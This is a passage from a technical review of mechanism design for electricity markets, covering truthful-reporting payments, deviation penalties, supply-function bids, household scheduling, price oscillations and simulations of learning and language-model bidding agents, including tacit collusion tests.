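Raising μ can cost honest participants money, because their needs may differ from the average for good reasons. Suppose w is €180, and an honest participant's report changes the estimated probabilities by a total of 0.1 compared with an average participant's report. With the quadratic score, the honest participant may have to pay up to 0.1μ, and the liar may keep up to 180²/2μ. These limits are equal, at about €40 each, when μ is about 402. If the total change were only 0.01, the best compromise would be about €13 each.

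In the simulated market, setting μ to 150 removed the prosumer's gain from under-reporting and cost an honest prosumer at most about $25 an hour, or 0.5 per cent of its earnings.

Koumpis and colleagues also applied the design to Greek data, treating low-voltage, medium-voltage and high-voltage customers as three participants. They searched for true demands and shares of real-time generation that would make the observed reports profitable. In their model, the new charge cut the average imbalance from 614 to 24 MWh and the real-time price from $200 to $20 per MWh, while the day-ahead price stayed at $80 per MWh.

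These results can't show that anyone in Greece under-reported strategically. The researchers kept only the days when reports fell short of consumption and required the fitted true demands to add up to actual consumption. The model therefore attributes the whole gap to under-reporting, whatever caused it.

### Penalties for departing from a plan

If an operator can read individual meters, a simpler option is to fine each home for the difference between its day-ahead report and its actual consumption. *Penalty mechanism in transactive energy* (Parrado-Duque, Henao and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways to bill homes whose software negotiates the next day's consumption with the local grid operator.

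Whether a home does best by reporting honestly depends on how its bill is calculated. Let e be actual consumption, r the report, π the price and α the penalty rate. If the home pays for what it reported plus a quadratic penalty, its bill is πr + α(r − e)², which it minimizes by under-reporting by π/(2α). If it pays for what it used plus the same penalty, the bill is πe + α(r − e)², and an honest report is best for any positive α. The table shows the result for a home that needs 3 kWh at 5 cents per kWh and would pay 15 cents if it reported honestly.

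| Penalty rate α | Best report if billed for the report (kWh) | Bill (cents) | Best report if billed for actual use (kWh) | Bill (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 14.4 | 3 | 15 |
| 50 | 2.95 | 14.9 | 3 | 15 |

Some earlier designs use a penalty proportional to the signed deviation, so the penalty becomes a reward when the home errs in one direction. In a simulation of two electrically heated houses, the software reported either the most the rules allowed or nothing. It made money from the operator this way, and raising the penalty rate increased its profit.

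Parrado-Duque and colleagues add that a penalty on the absolute size of the deviation, α|r − e|, would also make honest reporting the best choice. This is true when the home knows what it will use, but when it doesn't, the two penalties lead to different reports. Suppose a home uses 2 kWh on 60 per cent of evenings and 7 kWh on the other 40 per cent, when it charges a car. Its best report is the average, 4 kWh, under a quadratic penalty and the median, 2 kWh, under an absolute one. A hundred such homes would therefore report a total of 200 kWh under the absolute penalty but use 400 kWh on average. An operator that adds up reports to schedule power plants should prefer the quadratic penalty.

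Honest homes still pay penalties for being unpredictable. The home with the car would pay an average of 6α, or 30 cents an evening if α is 5 cents. In the simulation, the expected cost to one honest house rose by more than a third when α went from 5 to 100. At the highest rate, the house also gave up some warmth to stay close to its plan, which is wasteful if the operator could have covered the deviation cheaply. With prices that varied by hour, the operator ran a loss at the two lower penalty rates and a surplus at the highest, so its budget depended on penalties paid by honest households.

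The proof of honesty also treats the price as fixed, although the study's pricing formula raises the price by 2.24 cents for each kWh that homes report. When α is 5, a home that uses 3 kWh would lower its bill by reporting 0.67 kWh less than it uses. This incentive is weaker in a larger market.

A penalty on the deviation does little to deter the prosumer at the start of this section. If it knows that the others will be exactly 8 MWh short, leaving out 0.1 MWh is enough to raise the price. That earns it €180 and costs it €3 on its purchases. The penalty is only €1, even at a severe rate of €100 per squared MWh. Koumpis and colleagues' charge targets this kind of lie better because it depends on how much a report changes the probability of reaching the next step.

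### Batteries and homes whose needs keep changing

A battery's needs change from hour to hour, so it has to keep reporting them unless nothing unexpected can happen. In that case, the operator can ask for all the relevant information at the start, schedule the whole day and make one VCG payment. Ma and Kumar prove that honest reporting is still a dominant strategy there.

If random events lead the operator to run VCG again every hour, honesty is still an equilibrium but no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose battery B claims at noon to be nearly empty but reports its true charge at one o'clock. The noon payments are based on a plan that the operator will change after B's second report. Battery A's honest report was best for that plan, but another report might have been better given what actually happens. Ma and Kumar conjecture that no efficient mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy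 for agents in general.

They found an exception for agents with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed disturbances. Such an agent's state follows

xᵢ(t + 1) = aᵢxᵢ(t) + bᵢuᵢ(t) + wᵢ(t),

where xᵢ could be the gap between a battery's charge and its target, uᵢ is the power it receives, and wᵢ is a random disturbance with an average of zero. Its value in each period is qᵢxᵢ² + rᵢuᵢ², with qᵢ zero or negative and rᵢ negative.

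Each hour, the agent reports only the latest disturbance. The operator works out how the plan for all remaining hours should change, assuming no further surprises. It then pays the agent for the effect of that change on everyone else:

tᵢ(s) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ [value of j's plan after hour s's reports − value of j's plan before them] − hᵢ,

where hᵢ is an amount that agent i's report in that hour can't influence. The payments build up in layers, one for each hour's disturbances.

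Suppose two homes have heat stores, and a home that is x kWh below its target suffers discomfort worth x² cents every hour. The operator can move energy between them at no cost. With two hours left, home A reports an unexpected loss of 4 kWh. The operator moves 2 kWh from B to A, leaving both 2 kWh short. B's discomfort rises by 4 cents in each of the two hours, so A pays 8 cents, leaving aside hᵢ. An hour later, B reports a loss of 2 kWh. The operator moves 1 kWh back to B, so both are now 3 kWh short. A's discomfort in the last hour rises from 4 cents to 9, so B pays 5 cents. If B had claimed a loss of 4 kWh, it would have received 2 kWh and reduced its own discomfort by another 5 cents, but it would have paid 7 cents more.

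The layers work because the best response to a disturbance is proportional to its size. Future disturbances average zero, so the adjustments they cause also average zero, and a report made now doesn't change what the agent can expect to pay later. Ma and Kumar work backwards from the last hour to show that honesty is the only dominant strategy at each step, provided agents act rationally in later hours. In a simulation with two generators and two consumers, a generator earned 27.8 when it reported honestly, 25.4 when it shifted every report down by 0.1, and 25.2 when it shifted every report up by 0.1.

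The operator must already know each agent's a, b, q and r. In Ma and Kumar's counterexample, an agent that may also report these numbers exaggerates its q by 30 per cent and then claims never to experience a disturbance. Its expected utility rises from 0.629 to 0.631, which is enough to show that honesty is no longer dominant. They suggest that the operator could learn the numbers from a day-ahead VCG auction, where honesty is a dominant strategy. But that result covers only the day-ahead auction. An agent that expects the operator to reuse its reports in real time may have a reason to distort them, as the prosumer did.

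Real batteries also don't fit the model exactly. They can't charge beyond their capacity, and near that limit the best response to a disturbance is no longer proportional to its size. Disturbances that aren't normally distributed are a smaller problem, because the mechanism still achieves the best result possible with proportional responses.

To avoid a deficit, Ma and Kumar multiply the first term of the VCG charge, the others' welfare without agent i, by a constant c. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy if c doesn't depend on the reports. In a one-period example with four agents, any c between 1.13 and 1.19 covers the operator's costs without causing any agent to leave. When Ma and Kumar made one supplier's power much more expensive, so that it contributed little to the market, no suitable c existed. The approach therefore requires agents of roughly similar importance, which Ma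 and Kumar see as a reason for small consumers to join aggregators. An operator would probably have to estimate c from past results, and agents might then change their reports to influence the estimate.

### Cars that arrive and leave

The operator of a charging station doesn't know who will arrive next. Suppose a charger can serve one car an hour. Anna is there for two hours and values a charge at €10. Ben is there only for the first hour and values a charge at €8. If the station runs a separate second-price auction every hour, Anna wins in the first hour and pays €8. She could have charged for free in the second hour by plugging in an hour late.

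The station can remove this incentive by calculating the price when the car leaves. Each driver pays the lowest value she could have reported and still had her car charged at some point during her stay. If Anna had reported less than €8, her car would have charged after Ben's, so she pays nothing. Reporting a shorter stay can't lower this price, because it only removes chances to charge. Claiming a longer stay could lower it. If Anna had to leave after one hour but said she could stay for two, she would pay nothing instead of €8. The station must therefore check when cars actually leave.

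Honesty is then a dominant strategy for drivers who each want one charge, but the schedule can be poor. Anna takes the first hour and Ben goes without, for a total value of €10, when serving Ben first and then Anna would have produced €18. The loss can't exceed half of the best possible total, because whenever the best schedule serves a car that the station never serves, the station uses that hour to serve another car whose charge is worth at least as much.

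Auctions are harder to design when drivers want several units of power. Winning an early unit changes which competitors remain for later ones, so a driver who reports a higher value can win less power. In 2011, Enrico Gerding and colleagues designed an auction for electric cars that addresses this by sometimes leaving power unused, or "burning" it, either straight away or when the car departs. In simulations based on a British trial of electric cars, the auction used power more efficiently than a fixed price did, even after burning some of it.

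An operator with a good forecast of arrivals may not need to waste power. Ma and Kumar cite work by Parkes and Singh, and by Friedman and Parkes, on a "delayed" VCG mechanism for agents that come and go at random. This mechanism plans ahead, but it relies on a sound forecast and on the honesty of other drivers, so it offers only the weaker, Bayesian form of truthfulness. The operator could instead use an auction that is safe against any behaviour by other drivers, but that auction may waste charging capacity.

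## Choosing how much information agents must report

Under VCG, every agent must report a complete value or cost function. A home that can draw power at five levels in each of 24 hours has about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible schedules, and a complete report would include a value for each one. Simpler formats can leave out important facts. Most markets take a separate offer for each hour, so a generator that can change its output by only 50 MW an hour cannot include this limit in its offers.

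Singh, Kumar and Xie (2016), in *Decentralized Control via Dynamic Stochastic Prices*, add that agents may not want to report everything, because firms compete with each other and a home's consumption data can reveal how many people live there and what they do. Even if everyone agreed to share everything, the operator couldn't process it in time. An agent may not know its own costs either, since the cost of discharging a battery depends on what power will be worth later.

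### One-number bids

Johari and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Parameterized Supply Function Bidding*, reduce each supplier's report to a single number. If demand is D, a supplier that submits w promises to supply

S(p, w) = D − w/p

at any price p. With N suppliers, total supply equals demand at the price

p = Σᵢ wᵢ / ((N − 1)D).

A supplier's revenue is pD − w, where pD is the market's total revenue and w is the part the supplier gives up. A higher w means the supplier offers less at every price.

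No value of w is the truth about a supplier, because the best bid depends on the price it expects. Johari and Tsitsiklis therefore study the equilibrium (known as a Nash equilibrium) when each supplier takes its own effect on the price into account. If no supplier's next kWh costs less than the one before, they prove that

cost of production in equilibrium ≤ (1 + 1/(N − 2)) × lowest possible cost.

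The factor is 1.5 for four suppliers and about 1.056 for 20. With only two suppliers there is no equilibrium. The bound can't be improved, because some cost functions bring the loss arbitrarily close to it. When at least two suppliers produce, the same factor also limits how far the price can rise above its competitive level. The bound holds whatever the suppliers' relative sizes, so the loss disappears as the number of suppliers grows, even if one firm remains dominant.

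In equilibrium, each supplier behaves as if its marginal cost were multiplied by 1 + s/((N − 2)D), where s is its output. Suppose the neighbourhood uses this format and the grid connection bids as a fourth supplier. At the cheapest dispatch, A's inflated cost is 12 cents, B's is 16.8, C's is 22 and the grid's is 30. The ranking doesn't change, so A and B still supply 4 kWh each and C supplies 2, at a price of 22 cents. Under ordinary offers, C could push the price to almost 30.

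Prices stay low because the format commits everyone to supply more when the price rises, so a supplier that holds back loses sales quickly. But suppliers cannot always keep this commitment. The equilibrium bids are 132 for A and B, 176 for C and 220 for the grid. If C bids 186 by mistake, the price rises to 22.33 cents and the formula assigns A 4.09 kWh, although A can supply only 4. If C instead bids 166, the grid's share becomes negative, so the grid has to buy power. Johari and Tsitsiklis suggest capping what a supplier can owe in such cases.

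Letting suppliers declare their capacity would protect A but bring back a worse problem, equilibria in which total declared capacity exactly equals demand and prices are extremely high. Johari and Tsitsiklis cite an observation that generators behaved this way in California in 2000.

### Repeated exchanges of prices and quantities

The grid can bid 220 only if it knows that the price will be 22 cents. An operator can help agents find the price by exchanging several messages with them before delivery. In the scheme by Singh and colleagues, the operator announces prices for the coming hours, agents reply with the quantities they would choose, and the operator adjusts the prices until supply matches demand. For agents with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and normally distributed disturbances, repeating this exchange as events unfold maximizes welfare. The agents never have to describe their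 equipment or preferences, but the result holds only if they are price takers.

Pu and Garcia add payments meant for agents that can move the price. Suppose two generators have to supply 10 kWh, and each could supply all of it. At output x, one more kWh costs 10 + 2x cents from the first generator and 14 + 2x from the second, so the cheapest schedule is 6 kWh and 4 kWh. The operator starts from a tentative schedule of 4 and 6. A round then goes as follows:

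1. Each generator reports its marginal cost at the tentative schedule, which is 18 cents for the first and 26 for the second.
2. The operator finds the schedule that would be cheapest if these costs were constant. Here the first generator would supply everything.
3. The operator moves the tentative schedule part of the way there. If it moves a tenth of the way, the new schedule is 4.6 and 5.4 kWh.
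4. It pays each generator for the effect of the change on the other. The first receives 0.6 × 26 = 15.6 cents, and the second pays 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 cents.
5. It checks the reports against earlier rounds and repeats the process until the schedule is close to the best one.

This procedure applies VCG in small steps. The change lowers the total cost by 4.08 cents, and each generator gains 4.44 cents. The extra 0.36 cents arises because the operator values the whole step at the costs reported at the start of the step. Two steps of half the size would reduce this error to 0.18 cents.

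Without the check in step 5, an agent could report one kind of cost in early rounds and another in later rounds. Pu and Garcia's activity rule requires a generator to report a higher marginal cost whenever its scheduled output is higher, and a buyer to report a lower marginal value whenever its consumption is higher. If the first generator reported 18 cents at 4 kWh and then 17 cents at 4.6 kWh, the operator would exclude it from the market. The rule suits only agents whose marginal costs rise. Supplier A in the neighbourhood has a constant cost of 10 cents, so its honest reports would violate the rule.

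An agent can still lie by imitating some other rising cost curve from start to finish. Pu and Garcia prove that such a lie gains it at most

½LDM,

whatever consistent reports the others make. L measures how quickly marginal costs and values change, D limits how far apart two feasible schedules can be, and M is the sum of the squared step sizes. In this sense honesty is approximately a dominant strategy. If the steps are 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, M is about 0.105. Starting at 1/100 instead reduces M to about 0.010, but the operator then needs roughly ten times as many rounds to move the schedule as far.

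The payments also give every agent almost the entire welfare gain. To avoid a huge deficit, the operator estimates total welfare in advance and charges each agent a fee equal to that estimate. Honest agents lose money if the estimate is too high, and the operator can run a deficit if it is too low by more than a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of buyers and sellers. That margin is 5 per cent with 20 participants and 0.1 per cent with 1,000. Few operators could predict welfare that accurately before asking agents about their costs.

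When generators can only estimate their marginal costs, an honest generator may break the activity rule by accident. Pu and Garcia drop the rule in that case, which makes honesty only an approximate Nash equilibrium.

The operator tells each agent only its own schedule and payment, which makes collusion harder. Agents have less privacy from the operator, because each agent's reply reveals another point on that agent's cost curve.

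### Efficient equilibria without truthful messages

A mechanism can also reach the best schedule without asking anyone for the truth about themselves. In Rasouli and Teneketzis (2014), *Electricity Pooling Markets with Strategic Producers Possessing Asymmetric Information II*, each producer proposes a quantity eᵢ for itself and a price pᵢ. The operator arranges the producers in a circle and pays producer i

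tᵢ = pᵢ₊₁eᵢ − (pᵢ − pᵢ₊₁)² − 2pᵢζ²,

where ζ is the gap between total proposed output and demand. The next producer's proposal sets the price that producer i receives, so producer i can't raise it. The other terms are penalties for disagreeing about the price and for failing to match demand.

Suppose four producers must supply 10 kWh, and their marginal costs at output e are 10 + 2e, 12 + 2e, 14 + 2e and 16 + 2e cents. In the efficient equilibrium, they all propose a price of 18 cents and offer 4, 3, 2 and 1 kWh. The first producer makes a profit of 16 cents. If it proposed a price of 20 cents, it would still receive 18 and pay a penalty of 4 cents. If it offered only 3 kWh, its profit before penalties would fall to 15 cents and it would owe a penalty of 36 cents.

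Rasouli and Teneketzis prove that every equilibrium in which anyone produces minimises total cost. Producers don't lose by taking part, and consumers pay exactly what producers receive. But in another equilibrium, all producers propose a price and quantity of zero, and nobody gets any power. Producers can also gain by colluding. If the second producer proposes 19 cents instead of 18, the first earns 4 cents more on its sales and each pays a penalty of 1 cent, so together they gain 2 cents.

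Equilibria like these don't contradict the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem concerns agents that know only the probabilities of each other's values. Here, a producer can work out the price of 18 cents in advance only if it knows everyone's costs. Otherwise the producers have to find the equilibrium by trial and error, and Rasouli and Teneketzis knew of no procedure that is sure to reach it.

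*An Efficient Market Design for Electricity Networks with Strategic Users* is Rasouli and Teneketzis's version for networks. Users propose prices and voltage angles, which determine how power flows, for their own node and its neighbours, and the operator averages the proposed angles. Users need to know only the lines around them to write a message, but as before, that isn't enough to calculate the equilibrium. The paper also leaves open what happens when one company owns several plants, since the company might run one plant at a loss to congest a line and raise prices for another plant.

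Wei and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Management in Energy Communities*, provide a procedure for a related mechanism. A community buys power together and pays an extra charge for its highest daily use. Each member announces:

- how much it wants each day;
- what it expects to pay for each limit on the network;
- which days it expects to be the peak;
- a prediction of another member's use.

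For a 30-day bill and ten network limits, this comes to 100 numbers. Members receive what they ask for, and in equilibrium their payments add up to the energy company's bill. Wei and Anastasopoulos prove that repeated adjustments of prices and demands lead to an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium maximises welfare. The proof assumes that members follow the adjustment procedure and don't look for ways to profit during it.

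### Asking households only for times

Few households could state the marginal value of a kWh, but most know when they need their car charged. Yuan, Hang and colleagues describe a mechanism called Enki in *A Mechanism for Cooperative Demand-Side Management*. Each household reports a time window and a duration, such as two hours at any time between 6 and 10 pm. They assume that households report the duration honestly. The neighbourhood's cost in each hour grows with the square of its consumption, so spreading the load saves money. Enki schedules the least flexible households first and gives each the hours that add least to the peak.

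A household's flexibility score is

(length of window / duration) × (1 / average number of households that want each hour in the window).

If a household ignores its assigned time, Enki also gives it a defection score based on how much this raises the neighbourhood's cost. Enki divides the total bill according to

(share of all defection + ½) / (share of all flexibility + ½).

Suppose A needs an hour of power between 6 and 7 pm, while B and C each need an hour at any time between 6 and 8. If all three report honestly and use power at their assigned times, A pays about 40 per cent of the bill and the others about 30 per cent each. A could instead claim to be free from 6 to 8 and hope to be assigned the earlier hour. But if Enki assigned only A to the later hour and A used power at 6 anyway, all three would draw power at once, and A would pay 75 per cent of a much larger bill. On average, this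 lie would raise A's payment by more than half.

These incentives change with the size of the neighbourhood. Among 50 households, one that is twice as flexible as the rest pays only about 4 per cent less. The deterrent against ignoring their times is weaker when many households do so. A lone defector pays about three times as much as the others, but if ten households do equal damage, each pays only about 26 per cent more than an honest one.

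Enki always collects at least enough to cover the neighbourhood's costs. Yuan and colleagues argue that honesty is best on average when there are many households and the others are honest. Their proof compares an honest household with one whose lie leads it to defect, so it leaves out households that exaggerate their flexibility and happen to get the time they wanted. Enki doesn't guarantee voluntary participation in the strict sense, since a household's bill can exceed what its power is worth to it. Yuan and colleagues show that the average household still does better than if the neighbourhood had no schedule and split its bill by consumption.

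In simulations with 10 to 50 households, Enki's peaks and costs were close to those of the best schedule. With more than 40 households, finding the best schedule took around 600 times as long as Enki took. In a test of every window that one household among 50 could report, the true one gave it the best result.

Honesty was less obvious to people in an experiment where twenty computer science students played 16 rounds as households, alongside simulated ones. The students defected in 36 per cent of the first four rounds and 12.5 per cent of the last eight, when all the simulated households cooperated. Even then, they reported their exact window only 37.5 per cent of the time, and four students said afterwards that they hadn't understood the game. Software could report for households, although a reported window can still reveal when a home is empty.

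### When devices respond together

An operator that exchanges messages with agents before delivery can correct a bad price before anyone uses power, but a real-time price has physical effects immediately. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) studies consumers who respond to such prices without first telling the operator how they will respond. The operator bases the next price on recent demand, which creates the kind of loop that Keren and colleagues describe.

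Suppose the market is in balance at 100 MW and 20 cents per kWh. Generators supply 5 MW more for each extra cent, so the operator raises the next hour's price by 1 cent for every 5 MW of demand above 100. A fault then pushes the price to 25 cents for one hour. The table shows demand in MW when devices cut their use by 4 or 6 MW for each extra cent.

| Hour | 4 MW per cent | 6 MW per cent | 6 MW, damped price | 6 MW, limited response |
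|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 116 | 136 | 103 | 90 |
| 3 | 87 | 57 | 100 | 110 |
| 4 | 110 | 152 | 100 | 90 |
| 5 | 92 | 38 | 100 | 110 |

If consumers change their demand by 4 MW for each one-cent change in price, each swing is 0.8 times as large as the one before, and demand settles down. If they change it by 6 MW, each swing is 1.2 times as large as the one before. Each factor is the ratio of consumers' response to producers' response. Roozbehani and colleagues show that prices become more volatile as a more general version of this ratio rises, and that the system may become unstable once it exceeds one. Batteries and automatic controls raise the ratio because they make demand more responsive. These swings can occur even when every agent is honest. The price-taking result shows that a price of 20 cents would be efficient, but not that the market will reach it.

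In the damped case, the operator moves the price only halfway towards its new target each hour, and the swings almost disappear by the third hour. In the last column, after the first hour, demand can't change by more than 20 MW from one hour to the next. This stops the swings from growing, but demand keeps alternating between 90 and 110 MW. But if a power plant fails for the whole day, a damped price takes longer to reflect the shortage, and a limit on changes in demand holds back devices that could have helped. Agents can also profit from a predictable delay, for example by charging a battery before the rest of a price rise arrives.

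The operator could also calculate the price of 20 cents directly if devices reported how much they would cut for each extra cent. But bids alone don't guarantee stability. Nazir and Hiskens (2017), in *Load Synchronization and Sustained Oscillations Induced by Transactive Control*, simulated heating and cooling devices bidding in a local market and found that the devices can start to switch on and off together. The causes include sharp price changes, similar bids and a local line limit so low that demand repeatedly reaches it.

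A group of 1,000 air conditioners that each draw 3 kW half the time normally uses about 1.5 MW. If a high price turns them all off, the homes warm up together, and the devices may then all bid high and draw 3 MW at once. More varied bids or short random delays would keep them from all restarting at once. Enki reduces the problem by assigning households times to use power instead of announcing a cheap hour that every household might choose.

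## Testing a mechanism against agents that learn

Devices that respond together can cause problems even when they report honestly. Devices that learn from experience may not report honestly, even when honesty is a dominant strategy. The proof for VCG shows only that no lie earns more than the truth, so some lies may earn just as much. Software that learns from its profits can't distinguish those lies from the truth.

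Under VCG, supplier C in the neighbourhood makes a profit of 20 cents with any offer between 14 and 30 cents, so its profits give its software no reason to offer its true cost of 20. If the software settles on 29, C is no worse off, but the households' bill rises from 260 cents to 296. Some variation in the market helps. If imports cost 25 cents on some days, an offer of 29 sells nothing on those days, and C misses the 10 cents it would have earned by offering its true cost. Its software then has a reason to offer less than 25 cents, but still no reason to offer exactly 20.

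Agents that meet every day can base today's report on yesterday's prices, so each has to consider how its rivals will react. A proof of incentive compatibility for a single round does not account for these reactions.

### The market as a stochastic game

Keren and colleagues describe the usual model of such agents, a stochastic game. It consists of:

- states s, such as the charge in every battery, the weather and the lines in service;
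- actions aᵢ for each agent, such as an offer or a charging rate;
- probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that state s′ follows when the agents take actions a in state s;
- a reward Rᵢ for each agent in each round;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the weight of a reward that arrives one round later.

Each agent follows a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent searches for the policy with the highest average discounted total reward, Σₜ γᵗRᵢ(t). A home's software has to choose actions using only part of the state, usually the home's own meter readings and the published prices.

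If the operator fixes its mechanism in advance, the mechanism is part of the game's rules and turns offers into schedules and payments. An operator that adjusts the mechanism during the game becomes another player, with total welfare as its reward.

In reinforcement learning, a software agent tries different actions and shifts towards those that brought higher rewards. When every agent does this at once, each is learning about rivals that keep changing, so they are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, let alone a particular one.

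### Whose reward the software maximises

A researcher who simulates such a market has to choose the agents' rewards. Agents can have individual rewards, where each maximises its own utility, vᵢ(x) + tᵢ, or a shared team reward, where all maximise total welfare, Σⱼ vⱼ(x). Payments can also make individual rewards move with total welfare. Under VCG, for example, an honest agent's utility is W(x) − W₋ᵢ, the team reward minus an amount it can't influence.

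A shared reward makes sense for the heat pump, car and battery in one home, because the same household pays for all of them. When agents have different owners, an owner can gain by ignoring the shared reward. Under a uniform price, B's owner earns 24 cents if B's software maximises the team reward and offers honestly, but 30 if it maximises B's own profit and offers at 29. The operator can't tell which reward the software maximises, because it sees only the offers.

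A simulation with a shared reward can therefore show whether devices can coordinate, but not whether their owners will let them. VCG payments remove the owner's reason to switch. They also make learning easier in a large market, where one home's effect on total welfare is hard to detect among thousands of others. Subtracting W₋ᵢ removes most of what the other homes contribute, which makes that effect easier to detect.

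### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Tacit collusion means competitors keep prices or profits high without agreeing to do so. They need no side payments or shared plan, unlike the coalitions that exploit VCG.

It can arise in the combined market of two neighbourhoods, where a lone supplier can't gain by misreporting its cost. If the two Cs both offer at 29 cents instead of 20, the uniform price rises to 29, and each still sells 2 kWh but earns 18 cents instead of nothing. Either could undercut the other slightly, sell 4 kWh and earn almost 36 cents. But if the other C responds by offering at 20 cents from then on, the one that undercut earns nothing more. Keeping the price high is worth more if

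18/(1 − γ) ≥ 36,

which holds whenever γ is at least ½. In a market that clears every day, a day's delay costs almost nothing and γ is close to 1.

This calculation shows that high prices can last, but it doesn't show that software will learn to charge them. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple algorithms in a simulated market, unrelated to electricity, can learn to charge high prices without communicating or being told to collude. According to the literature review in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025), other experiments found such collusion to be fragile.

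### Telling collusion from market power

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a supplier behind a congested transmission line can raise its price on its own. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to distinguish collusion from this local market power. They simulated four generators on a seven-node network, in 18 versions that varied demand, cost differences, and whether the lines had limits. Each generator's software chose how steeply its offers rose above cost, and was trained for 100,000 rounds.

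Mark-ups were modest without line limits and much higher with them. Market power alone could produce this pattern. Any three of the generators could meet even the highest demand, so no single generator is pivotal until the lines reach their limits.

The researchers then picked three cases that looked suspicious and applied three tests:

1. Force one generator to pursue its best immediate profit, and see whether the others punish it by cutting their offers and later relent.
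2. Retrain the agents with very little memory or concern for the future, and see whether prices fall.
3. Let the agents take turns to make their most profitable immediate move, and see whether early gains give way to lower profits than before.

In the two cases with low demand, the first and third tests gave the results expected from collusion. In the case with medium demand, the other generators did not punish the one that deviated, and it kept its gain, so Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute the high prices in that case to market power.

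The second test is harder to interpret. Offers didn't consistently fall in any of the three cases, so a large part of the mark-up doesn't depend on memory or patience. The researchers still count the test as supporting collusion in the two low-demand cases, because the punishment disappeared. But an agent with almost no memory can hardly react to a rival's change for any reason, and cutting an offer after a rival does so can also be ordinary competition. During training, part of the learning system could also use joint information about the market, which real competitors wouldn't share. The study makes tacit collusion plausible in two small markets, and the researchers describe the results as a warning rather than a conclusion.

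### Learners that missed the joint gain

In larger markets, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026, *PowerMarketJax*) found learners that earned less than half of the possible joint profit. They trained four kinds of learning agent in five simulated markets and compared them with honest bidders.

In a day-ahead market with 66 British generators, the agents learned to offer at about 1.5 times their cost. At that level, no generator could gain by raising its offer alone, although their total profit would have been higher if all had offered at twice their cost. In the real-time market, mark-ups fell during training to 4 per cent for one kind of learner and to between 24 and 40 per cent for the others. In the market for reserves, a generator could gain at most £80,000 a day by raising its reserve offer alone. If all had raised their reserve offers to £150 per MWh, they would have gained £9.05 million.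 The learners earned between £0.56 million and £3.69 million more than honest bidders.

These agents exploited market power where they had it, but there is little sign that they coordinated. This is only partly reassuring, because learning software can miss a profitable strategy, as it did in a market for local flexibility. In that market, a grid operator pays battery aggregators their own asking price to relieve a crowded line. All the learners stayed near the minimum price. In some versions of the market, an aggregator acting alone could have earned more by asking for over three times the minimum, but a small increase lost it sales to cheaper rivals. Software that improves in small steps therefore lowers its price again before it finds the larger profit, though a different learning method might find it.

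The same agents found another way to raise their income. They planned to charge their batteries when this would add to congestion on the line, so the operator had to buy more congestion relief. With 24 aggregators, the share of hours in which the operator bought relief rose from 5.0 to 18.7 per cent. This is the inflated baseline that the Yu review warned about, and the agents produced it without being programmed to. The effect largely disappeared when the operator excluded the extra charging from the baseline.

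A fourth result is that a strategy's profit can depend on how many homes use it. In a local auction among 1,200 Belgian households, a single home gained €1.13 a day by charging its battery at midday and discharging it in the evening. Once about 210 to 240 homes did the same, the price difference between midday and evening shrank so much that each of them lost money. A test with only one such home would greatly overstate what an aggregator could earn by giving every home the same software.

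### Three price rules and one set of batteries

The markets in *PowerMarketJax* differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of the price rule. *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading* (Eschenbaum and Greber, 2026) keeps the households fixed and changes the rule. Its community has three agents with batteries and three without, and can sell to the grid at 5 cents per kWh and buy from it at 30. Eschenbaum and Greber trained the battery agents once to account for their own effect on the price and once to ignore it, and the difference between the two results measures the harm from market power.

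The comparison covers three pricing rules. The first sets prices by the ratio of supply to demand. The second, the mid-market rate, starts from a fixed 17.5 cents and adjusts the price for whichever side has the excess. The third, a linear rule, lowers the price by 2.5 cents for each extra kWh of net supply.

| Effect of market power (dollars per day) | Supply-demand ratio | Mid-market rate | Linear |
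|---|---|---|---|
| Community's extra cost of trading with the grid | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Gain to the three battery owners | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Loss to the three other households | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Under the linear rule, almost everything the other households lose goes to the battery owners. Under the supply-demand ratio, most of it is wasted, because the owners hold back power in the evening and the community buys from the grid instead. The mid-market rate removes the incentive to hold back, but it also removes the reason to run a battery purely for trading. A designer should therefore compare the total cost under each rule as well as the damage from market power, because a rule can deter manipulation simply by making storage not worthwhile.

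The effect of market power also depended on how many agents owned the storage. In a smaller community, market power raised costs by 37 per cent when one agent owned all the storage, 17 per cent with two owners and 1 per cent with three. However, more than a third of this improvement comes from the benchmark, which is the cost with batteries that ignored their effect on the price. That cost rose from $2.02 to $2.28 a day as the number of owners grew, although total storage stayed the same. The benchmark agents may have learned less well when there were more of them.

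Letting the agents see past prices raised the cost of market power from 9 to 20 per cent, but results varied widely between training runs. Each simulated day is independent, so no agent can punish another the next day. The experiment therefore measures what agents gain individually and can't detect tacit collusion.

### Language models as bidders

A language model can bid sensibly without thousands of practice rounds. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) had GPT-5 mini bid in a local auction with ten buyers and ten sellers, where the price was set halfway between bids and offers. Households could also buy from the grid at 20 cents per kWh or sell to it at 10. Over 100 rounds, the auction price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising. With a simpler learning algorithm, it settled at about 16.5.

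The researchers compare these prices with an equilibrium of 15 cents and conclude that the sellers exploited the buyers, but 15 cents is only one of many equilibria in this auction. If everyone bids 18 cents, a seller who asks for less still receives 18, one who asks for more loses the sale, and a buyer who bids less has to pay the grid 20. The same is true of any common price between 10 and 20 cents, because supply and demand are equal and every seller already sells everything. The rise therefore shows that sellers took 8 cents of the 10-cent gain from trade instead of 4, but not that they passed up a chance to undercut each other. Trading volume stayed high, so the households as a group lost little or nothing.

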